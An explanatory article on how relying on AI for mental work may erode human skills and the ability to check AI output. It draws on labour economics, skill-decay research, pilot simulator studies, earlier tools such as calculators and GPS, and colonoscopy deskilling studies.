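# Reliance on AI for mental work, and its effects on human skill and oversight

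## Machines for physical work and machines for mental work

Reliance on AI for mental work means using software for reading, reasoning, writing, diagnosis and programming that people would otherwise do themselves. It interests researchers because people who stop using a skill may lose it, and beginners who never have to use it may never gain it. People also use these skills to check a machine's work, so losing them could weaken human control over AI as well as harm the individuals.

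Machines have taken over human work for centuries, but for most of that time the work was physical. How far that experience applies to mental work depends on exactly what a machine takes over, and economists have fairly precise terms for that.

### Tasks, skills and the reach of the computer

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, distinguish tasks from skills. A task is a unit of work that produces output, and a skill is a worker's capability for doing tasks. Jobs are bundles of tasks, and a machine seldom does all of them. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an economic model from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI systems, uses a nurse as an example. AI leaves some of the nurse's tasks unchanged, helps with others, does others entirely and creates some new ones.

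A tool substitutes for a worker's effort when it does the worker's task, so the employer needs less of that effort. It complements the effort when it makes each hour of work more valuable. The same machine can substitute for some workers and complement others. An excavator, for example, replaces a crew with shovels and makes its operator far more productive.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the standard account of which tasks computers take over and which they enhance. It classifies tasks as manual or cognitive, and as routine or nonroutine. A task is routine in this sense if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how easy people find it. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but both tasks counted as nonroutine in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules. The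 philosopher Michael Polanyi had described this difficulty in 1966, writing that "we can know more than we can tell."

| Kind of task | Examples | Effect that Autor and colleagues predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Computers substitute for workers |
| Nonroutine cognitive | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, testing hypotheses, managing people | Computers complement workers |
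| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Computers substitute for workers |
| Nonroutine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way |

Their formal model is short. Output Q depends on routine labour L_R, nonroutine labour L_N and computer capital C:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The model adds computers (C) and routine labour (L_R) together, treating them as interchangeable. As computing gets cheaper, the wage for routine work such as bookkeeping therefore has to fall with it. An extra unit of nonroutine labour (L_N), such as a lawyer's work, adds β × [(L_R + C) / L_N]^(1−β) to output, which grows as C grows. If β is one half and cheap computers quadruple the quantity in square brackets, the value of an extra unit of nonroutine work doubles.

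To test this, Autor and colleagues combined US government descriptions of what each occupation involves with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. They set the average job of 1960 at the 50th percentile for each kind of task. By 1998 the average had risen to about 59 for nonroutine analytic work and 62 for nonroutine work with people, and had fallen to 44 for routine cognitive work. The shifts were concentrated in industries that computerised fast, and were small in the 1960s, before computers spread. This correlation across industries is weak and does not come from an experiment. Computer use accounts for 1 to 12 per cent of the variation among industries, depending on the decade and the kind of task. Their account has still described the average well enough to shape two decades of research.

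Tasks that the 2003 model placed beyond computerisation can now be computerised. Autor and colleagues wrote that creative and problem-solving tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, because computers needed explicit instructions. In a footnote, they mentioned neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, as a technology with little role so far. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and they can produce a diagnosis or a legal draft without anyone writing down the rules for doing so.

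### Three early ideas about amplifying thought

In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, finished in November 1947, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared machines that could do mental work with those that had taken over physical work. The first industrial revolution, he wrote, devalued the human arm, because no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The next would devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought that skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first, but that the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Alarmed, he raised the matter with American trade union officials, who listened sympathetically but could do little about it.

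Wiener's argument there is about price. A steam shovel makes digging cheap whether or not the digger's arm grows weaker, and a cheap substitute for thought could ruin a clerk's wages without affecting the clerk's mental ability. The comparison with the arm can't show whether that ability also changes.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was more hopeful. His *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) begins with the Romans, who faced engineering problems that exceeded human strength and could think of no better solution than stronger slaves. Watt's steam engine eventually solved the problem. A modern workman, whose muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, commands a thousand horsepower. Ashby wanted to amplify the intellect by the same ratio, which he estimated would give the user an IQ of a million.

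Ashby's method rests on his view that intelligence is the power of appropriate selection. He argued that producing answers is trivially easy. For example, a correct equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from 50 possibilities, can be encoded in 73 binary digits. If the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as binary digits, a cubic centimetre of air produces that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, along with every wrong equation of the same length. The hard part is choosing the correct one, so amplifying intelligence means amplifying the power to select.

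This can happen in two stages, much as a stoker who shovels coal keeps a whole factory running. Ashby gave the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He picks Green, and a choice between two options is one bit of selection. That choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby suggested that people could similarly tell a machine that they wanted a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine would then try different arrangements until it found one that met these conditions.

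The person still has to say what would count as a solution. This is less work than finding one, which is the whole appeal of the approach, but it isn't trivial, because a miserable society could meet all three of Ashby's conditions and someone would have to notice the misery.

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted people to stay much more involved in the work. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, and he counted better understanding as a gain in its own right. He imagined an architect designing a building at a screen while a computer, which he called the "clerk", did the calculating and drawing. The architect enters a slab floor and concrete walls, looks at the result, adjusts it, and asks the clerk whether sun glare off the windows will blind drivers on the road above.

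Engelbart hesitated before borrowing the term "intelligence amplification" from Ashby, because he did not aim to make individual people more intelligent. In his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to a system made up of a person, tools, language, methods, and the training to use them. He counted training as one of four means of augmentation, on a level with the machinery. He also tested the reverse of augmentation by tying a pencil to a brick and trying to write with it. The writing was slower, larger and less precise. This was barely an experiment, but it illustrates that what looks like a person's ability may come partly from the tool.

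In economists' terms, Ashby's amplifier substitutes for human selection, while Engelbart's computer complements human understanding. Both men called the result amplification, and people who describe AI as an amplifier still tend not to say which kind they mean.

### Language models and agents in late 2026

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. It can draft a letter, summarise a contract, explain a test result or write a program, usually within seconds or minutes. An AI agent is a system, generally built around a language model, that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human input between them. For example, an agent repairing a program can search the files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail.

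ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to figures from OpenAI's Adam Fry in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview published in November. People use it more often and for a broader range of tasks over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Coding was the largest single use of Claude in February 2026, at 35 per cent, according to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder. Researchers use Claude most for data analysis, which made up 33.7 per cent of the 207,049 sessions behind EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

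Anthropic also tries to measure the difference between Engelbart's kind of use and Ashby's. It calls use augmentation when people collaborate with Claude and automation when they delegate to it. The split is close to even in its chat product, where augmentation made up 53 per cent of conversations in February 2026 and 52 per cent three months earlier, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Businesses that connect their own software directly to the model delegate far more. In September 2025 Anthropic found automation in 77 per cent of such uses. That share later fell sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how Anthropic classifies workflows. Augmentation does not necessarily mean that the user learned something, because the labels describe only the form of an exchange, and a person can go back and forth with a model for an hour and leave every decision to it.

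Anthropic is probably the most advanced case on record of reliance on AI for mental work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose in code, sales and contracts. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees had begun building tools to keep track of it. Anthropic sells AI and employs enthusiasts for it, which makes it a poor guide to the average office, and Wilmers and colleagues present it only as a possible leading indicator. Elsewhere the change looks slower. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reported in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often came from reorganising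 roles around the AI.

### The same work from different people

In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define cognitive offloading as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Technology Networks, in its account of their review, adds an accountant using a calculator. People offload when they believe, sometimes mistakenly, that the tool will do better than they would. The term has since been extended to AI, where it covers handing over all or part of any mental task.

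When an AI can do a whole task, the finished work may no longer show how skilled the person is. Teachers and employers judge people by what they produce, which is reasonable as long as the product depends on the person. Suppose an AI's attempt at a task would score 8 out of 10, and each person hands in the better of the AI's attempt and their own. Someone who would have scored 3 alone and someone who would have scored 7 both hand in an 8, and the marker learns only that neither would have scored above 8 unaided. If the AI does only part of the task, skill still shows in the rest. The example also assumes that both people can tell which attempt is better, but the one who would have scored 3 may well be unable to.

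A claim about someone's skill has to be based on how well they do the task without AI. Their performance with AI shows how good the work is, which is also worth knowing.

Suppose two programmers work at an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice for delivery. The first reproduces the fault, reads the code, suspects the basket page, and discovers that the program adds the charge again whenever a customer goes back a page. She moves one line and writes a test. The second pastes the complaint into an AI system, receives the same one-line change and test, sees the test pass and submits the change. Because the repairs are identical, their manager can't tell from them whether the second programmer is an expert who could have found the fault in twenty minutes but had more important work to do, or someone who has no idea why the change works.

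The difference between the two programmers would show if the AI were unavailable or wrong. For instance, the AI might have proposed subtracting one delivery charge at the checkout whenever the total looked too high. That fix would pass a simple test but undercharge customers who had ordered two separate deliveries. To reject it, a programmer has to understand what caused the fault, which the first programmer worked out and the second may not have.

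A crane supplies force, but the people around it still judge whether the load is level, whether the ground will hold and when to stop. They do not need to be strong to see that a lift is going wrong. An AI system that diagnoses a patient or repairs a program also supplies some of the judgement. To check its work, a person needs the same ability that the system has made it unnecessary to use.

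## Does it matter that the work is mental?

This overlap between doing mental work and checking it is one reason to think that relying on machines for mental work differs in kind from relying on them for physical work. Two other reasons are that mental skills might fade faster than physical ones, and that they might be more general, so losing one would harm more of what a person does.

Experiments can show how fast skills fade. Looking at tools that people have relied on for decades helps in judging the other two reasons. Some of these tools took over mental work without much harm.

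### How fast mental and physical skills fade

Psychologists measure skill decay by training people on a task, testing them, leaving them without practice for a while and testing them again. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results of this kind. They put every result on a common scale:

d = (average score after the break − average score before it) / standard deviation of the scores

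A d of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation. The mean d was −0.75 for physical tasks, which depend on strength, endurance or coordination (69 results), and −1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making (109 results). If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would score at about the 23rd percentile of the original group on a physical task when retested, and at about the 13th on a cognitive one. Cognitive skills faded more, but physical skills also faded a good deal.

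The difference that mental work makes is probably smaller than the gap of 0.40. People can rehearse a mental task in their heads, which is why some earlier researchers expected mental skills to last longer. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which participants rehearsed, because they counted rehearsal as practice. Outside a laboratory, however, a bookkeeper can rehearse a method on the bus.

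Researchers also measured the two groups of tasks differently. Speed declines much less than accuracy during a break (−0.32 against −1.00), and speed was the measure in 19 of the 69 physical results but only 14 of the 109 cognitive ones. By a rough calculation that ignores sample sizes, this imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 0.1. About three-quarters of the cognitive results came from artificial exercises, compared with two-fifths of the physical ones. Arthur and colleagues had too few results to separate these influences. The cognitive results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83, so many mental skills declined less than the average physical one.

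Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, adds that half of the breaks lasted a week or less, only 2 per cent lasted more than a year, and the tasks included memorising nonsense syllables. These conditions are very different from those of a lawyer who has let an AI draft contracts for five years. However, Tatel also reports figures from a later meta-analysis of work-related training by Wang and colleagues, which shared only eight articles with the 1998 one and found an effect in the same direction. Tasks with high mental and low physical demands had a d of −0.35, while tasks with the opposite profile had a d of +0.23, meaning people did slightly better on these after the break.

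Physical skills fade too. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's work, covers 1,344 results for skills that involve movement. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months without much use, and half of the speed after about 13 months. The analysis excluded purely mental tasks, so it can't show which kind of skill fades faster, but it makes it hard to believe the popular idea that physical skills last forever while mental ones vanish. Tatel suggests that the saying about never forgetting how to ride a bicycle is about relearning. Early experimenters who taught themselves typing or juggling and then stopped for years got worse, but they needed far less practice to recover than they had needed to learn. Faster relearning helps people who have a few weeks to practice, but it helps less when someone has to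 take over from a machine immediately.

### Pilots who can still fly but lose their place

Airline pilots are a closer match for people who use AI, because they keep working while automation does much of the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

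The pilots still flew well by hand. When they flew the arrival without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they left their course on one of 48 assignments and strayed more than ten knots from their assigned speed on seven. With the autopilot on, they never left their course and strayed that far from their speed on four. The difference was not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

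Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point on the route. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all had trained to do but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven missed or misplaced the point at which a pilot must give up an attempted landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on their charts. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most of the trouble came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of these things is "flat-out intellectual work".

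The pilots also had difficulty with instrument faults, and found it much easier to notice a fault than to work out which instrument was right. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation between pilots). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but a study of 16 pilots is only weak evidence for it. Distractible pilots might also make more errors for reasons unrelated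 to lost skill.

A bigger problem is that nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't establish how much skill they had lost. It also has no common scale for comparing a wrong heading with an unsteady speed. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, partly fills the gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned control of the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position got significantly worse.

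Mental skills probably fade somewhat faster, but the evidence comes mostly from remembering steps and keeping track of a situation, neither of which is quite the same as judging an argument or diagnosing a patient. Participants in decay experiments also stopped practising altogether, whereas people who use AI still do some of the thinking. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that research on AI use has mostly been short-term or correlational, and does not establish that people stay worse at a task once the AI is gone. Some studies of clinicians come closer to showing this. So far, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or less is a weak reason to treat mental work as a separate case.

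### What people lost to four earlier tools

Power steering is the easy case. It may have made drivers' arms a little weaker, but hardly anything else they do depends on being able to turn a heavy wheel. If it fails, the wheel stiffens and the driver notices at once. As with the crane, checking the result takes no strength, because the driver only has to look at the road.

The pocket calculator is a harder case, because arithmetic supports so much else. A child who can't multiply will struggle with fractions and then with algebra. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on teaching mathematics to children aged 9 to 14 in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, drawing on 66 meta-analyses that covered more than 3,000 studies. Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice* quotes their conclusion that when teachers combine calculators with the teaching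 of mental and other methods, calculators can be very effective in improving pupils' ability to calculate without one, and pupils tend to use them less and more sensibly. Hodgen and colleagues rated the strength of this evidence as high. They recommended that primary pupils should not use calculators every day, and that secondary pupils should have freer access.

This is good evidence against the idea that a tool for mental work must weaken the mind, and it rightly measures unassisted performance. But the pupils' teachers kept teaching them arithmetic, so the finding applies to calculators used alongside practice. It doesn't cover people who use a calculator instead of ever learning arithmetic, or adults who gave up long division thirty years ago, most of whom have probably lost the skill and seldom miss it.

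People who rely on a calculator can still catch many of their own typing errors. Someone who wants 38 × 52 and sees 19,760 can reason that 40 × 50 is 2,000, so an extra zero has slipped in. Checking requires a rough sense of number, which takes much less skill than exact multiplication. The Education Endowment Foundation's announcement, *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, suggests teaching pupils to estimate difficult calculations before they work them out on a calculator.

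With satellite navigation, losing the skill is more closely tied to losing the ability to check the device. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, found that drivers with more lifetime use of GPS had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested only 13 drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to have declined more. The drivers also chose for themselves how much to use GPS. If the effect is real, drivers lose both knowledge of particular routes and some ability to build a mental map of a new place. They need that ability when the signal fails or the device chooses an absurd route, which a driver with no idea where the destination lies may not recognise. Usually this doesn't matter much, because the mistake becomes obvious on arrival and the driver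 is only delayed. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had a similar problem with far less room for error.

Compilers are the best example for people who think the worry about mental work is overdone. A compiler translates code from a language such as C into the instructions that a processor carries out. Before compilers, programmers wrote those instructions themselves in assembly language, roughly one line for each. This was skilled mental work. Most programmers today can't do it, and that hasn't caused serious problems. A few specialists still learn assembly language for work on operating systems, cryptography or security, and other programmers write larger programs.

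Most programmers never inspect what the compiler produces, yet they have good reasons to trust it. The definition of the programming language specifies what each line must do, and compiler developers can test their work against that definition. A fault in a popular compiler affects so many users that somebody is likely to find it. Above all, the programmer still decides exactly what the program should do.

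Asking AI for code in English differs from the earlier steps in this progression because English requests don't have exact meanings. "Stop charging customers twice for delivery" would fairly describe both the good repair and the bad one at the online shop. No language definition can settle which repair is correct, so someone has to know what the shop wanted and then either read the code or think of a test that would expose the bad repair.

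The compiler also shows that a skill can be mental without being very general. Assembly language was demanding, but few other activities depended on it. People use close reading and the ability to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow at work, at the doctor's and in the voting booth, so losing either would do more damage. But people also practise general skills in many situations, which should make them harder to lose. A shop assistant whose till adds up the bill still estimates prices and measures shelves. The skill would get seriously out of practice only if a tool took over most of those occasions. Calculators and satellite navigation each cover one type of occasion, whereas the same AI system can summarise a contract and write a letter to a grieving relative. The generality of a skill is therefore a reason for concern mainly about people who use AI for nearly everything.

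### Tools as parts of the mind

A more fundamental objection is that human thinking has always depended on tools, and that performance without them is the wrong thing to measure. Worries about such dependence are at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejects writing because it will make people forgetful and give them the appearance of wisdom without the reality. The king was partly right, since few literate people can recite an epic poem. But writing also preserves ideas, including this complaint, and hardly any literate people would give up reading to get that kind of memory back.

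The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers developed the objection in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and records what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, where someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the address in the notebook is already one of Otto's beliefs, because it does the same job as a memory. If they are right, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing someone else after removing part of their brain. He would do badly, but that wouldn't show that he can't find museums.

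Clark extended this argument to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that combine the brain with outside resources, and that AI is the latest of these. He points out that human Go players began to make more novel moves after programs surpassed them. He accepts that people will have to become better at judging what to trust, and when.

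A drop in unassisted performance matters if people will sometimes have to manage without the tool, or if something else they value depends on the skill. Neither condition usually holds for writing or compilers, so these examples seriously challenge the view that every such drop is harmful.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, agree that people have long used tools for memory and calculation, often reorganising their mental work without any general decline. But they argue that earlier tools supported separate functions, whereas AI also explains, brings evidence together, weighs the alternatives and recommends what to do. Otto's notebook holds the museum's address, but he can't use it to judge whether the exhibition is worth seeing. *Position* presents no new data, and it places the danger in unstructured delegation rather than in skill loss as such. The difference it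 describes still seems real for at least some uses. Asking an AI to alphabetise a bibliography is much like using a calculator, but asking whether to accept a settlement means asking it to weigh the options and recommend one.

Clark and Chalmers' conditions for counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind make the difference clearer. Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it and believes what he finds without question. Clark and Chalmers also considered requiring that he had consciously accepted the information earlier, though they were unsure about this. Otto's notebook meets that condition because he wrote the entries himself, but a diagnosis that an AI produced a minute ago does not. A person checking an AI also has to avoid the unquestioning belief that helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind, and it is hard to think with a tool and scrutinise it at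 the same time.

People relied on doctors and lawyers for explanations, advice and some judgements long before AI. Most patients could never check a diagnosis themselves, but they are protected because another doctor, who learned to diagnose by doing it, can check it for them. If both doctors come to depend on the same AI, patients lose that protection even though their own skills haven't declined.

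## Loss of skill in experienced professionals

Doctors can keep checking each other's diagnoses only if the experienced ones keep their skills. Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a machine takes over the work. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in precision medicine, describes one common explanation, substitution followed by atrophy, in which a machine takes over a task, doctors practise it less, and their skill weakens. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, defines deskilling as a decline in skill caused by doctors practising less on their own. A trainee patent lawyer who lets AI do the drafting may never learn to draft, but this is a different problem because the trainee never had the skill to lose.

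### Telling lost skill from other changes

The word "deskilling" also has an older meaning, which applies to jobs. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman argued that managers split skilled trades into simple tasks and move the planning into an office so that they can pay workers less and control them more closely. A machinist whose workshop is reorganised in this way may still be excellent at the trade, although the job no longer requires it. People can also lose skills that their jobs still require. The Boeing pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator still had to know where the aircraft was, and many of them lost track of it.

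A drop in effort can look like lost skill. A doctor who expects software to catch whatever she misses may look less carefully. Her results will then get worse straight away but recover as soon as she has a reason to concentrate, whereas a lost skill takes practice to get back.

Some skills also stop being useful. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. These surgeons had never learned the older technique, but the same applies to surgeons who have forgotten it. Patients are no worse off as long as the newer methods can handle the complications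 that arise.

To show that AI causes deskilling, researchers have to measure how well people do a task without it, both before they start using it and afterwards. They also need a comparison group of similar people who don't use it, because performance can change for other reasons:

effect of AI use = (change in unassisted score among users) − (change in unassisted score among non-users)

If AI users' scores fall from 30 to 24 while non-users' scores fall from 30 to 27, only three of the six points the users lost are due to the AI. The three main studies of experienced doctors, all on colonoscopy, have no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Retesting users after a few weeks without AI would help distinguish lost skill from reduced attention.

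### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look in the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks anything in the video that looks like a polyp.

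Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres installed AI detection software at the end of 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

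The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range of true values that fits the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.69 (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.89), which means the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31 per cent. The odds are the number of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma divided by the number in which they didn't.

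Detection fell at all four centres and only four endoscopists improved, which would be worrying if the AI caused it. The doctors still found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. The fall seems to have been mostly in less dangerous growths, although there were too few advanced adenomas and cancers to be sure.

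Much of the fall also came from a few people. The detection rate of the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Compared with each group's earlier rate, the women accounted for about two-thirds of the lost detections, although they did only about a quarter of the later colonoscopies. It is hard to see why AI would affect women so much more. Rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, since more ordinary results tend to follow an unusually good three months.

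#### Patients, workload and effort

The biggest problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at almost the same time, on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. That is possible, but the study didn't count screening procedures, so some of the extra work may have replaced screening that the doctors no longer did.

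A change in the patients seems at least as likely. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but patients from a waiting list may differ in ways that nobody recorded. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) expects that some such difference remains. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

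On days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 per cent before the software was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. Such software raises detection in most randomised trials. If it did so here, something else was lowering detection on days with and without AI. This could happen if the patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had become less careful whether or not they were using the software.

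Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. After AI was introduced, they still did 47 per cent of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, so they kept practising. Even with little practice, the movement skills in Tatel's analysis took months to fade by half. Osmani asks whether someone with 27 years of experience could really lose skill within three months, or had just changed habits. Budzyń and colleagues also explain the fall mainly by effort. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

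In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a reasonable way to run a clinic, and the steady number of advanced adenomas is consistent with it. But nobody measured whether the doctors got better at anything else, so there is no direct evidence that they reallocated their skill.

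Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions. One of their hypotheses is that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, randomised trials that compare procedures with and without AI will exaggerate the software's benefit. Zhou replied that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unassisted group had used AI at all.

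### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that was planned in advance and removed the AI completely in its final phase. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and the analysis covers 5,013. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

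The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of them had a lower rate afterwards than before, and three had a higher one. The inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while using the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards.

The apparent lasting gain for the inexperienced doctors in that last figure mostly reflects who was working. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. The gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors.

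| Study and group | Before AI | After exposure, without AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The Polish odds ratio is adjusted for patient characteristics and the Norwegian ones are not.

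The third study followed doctors for longer. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) put detection software in half the examination rooms of one Japanese centre and tracked results from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI with 2,356 done without it, matched on patient characteristics. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Endoscopists who had detected adenomas in at least 25 per cent of colonoscopies before AI kept improving in the rooms without it. The others showed no significant change.

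These results are encouraging, but over three years ordinary learning could hide a small loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the findings but notes that they come from a single centre and that the team included developers of the software.

### Why the Polish and Norwegian results differ

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The confidence intervals for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a true odds ratio anywhere in that range would fit both studies. In that range, a doctor who starts at 28 per cent would lose about two to five percentage points. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so it could fairly easily be due to chance.

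The intervals are wide because neither study had enough colonoscopies to measure a small change precisely. Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to pick up a five-point rise in detection, and it had roughly a thousand colonoscopies by experienced doctors in each phase. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between doctors, a study of that size would miss a true three-point fall about two-thirds of the time. Their result is decent evidence against a large lasting loss but weak evidence against a small one.

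The studies also counted different things. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, confirmed in a laboratory, while the Norwegian study counted only polyps that the doctor estimated to be at least 5 millimetres. If reliance on AI mainly makes doctors miss tiny adenomas, the effect would show up in the Polish results but not the Norwegian ones.

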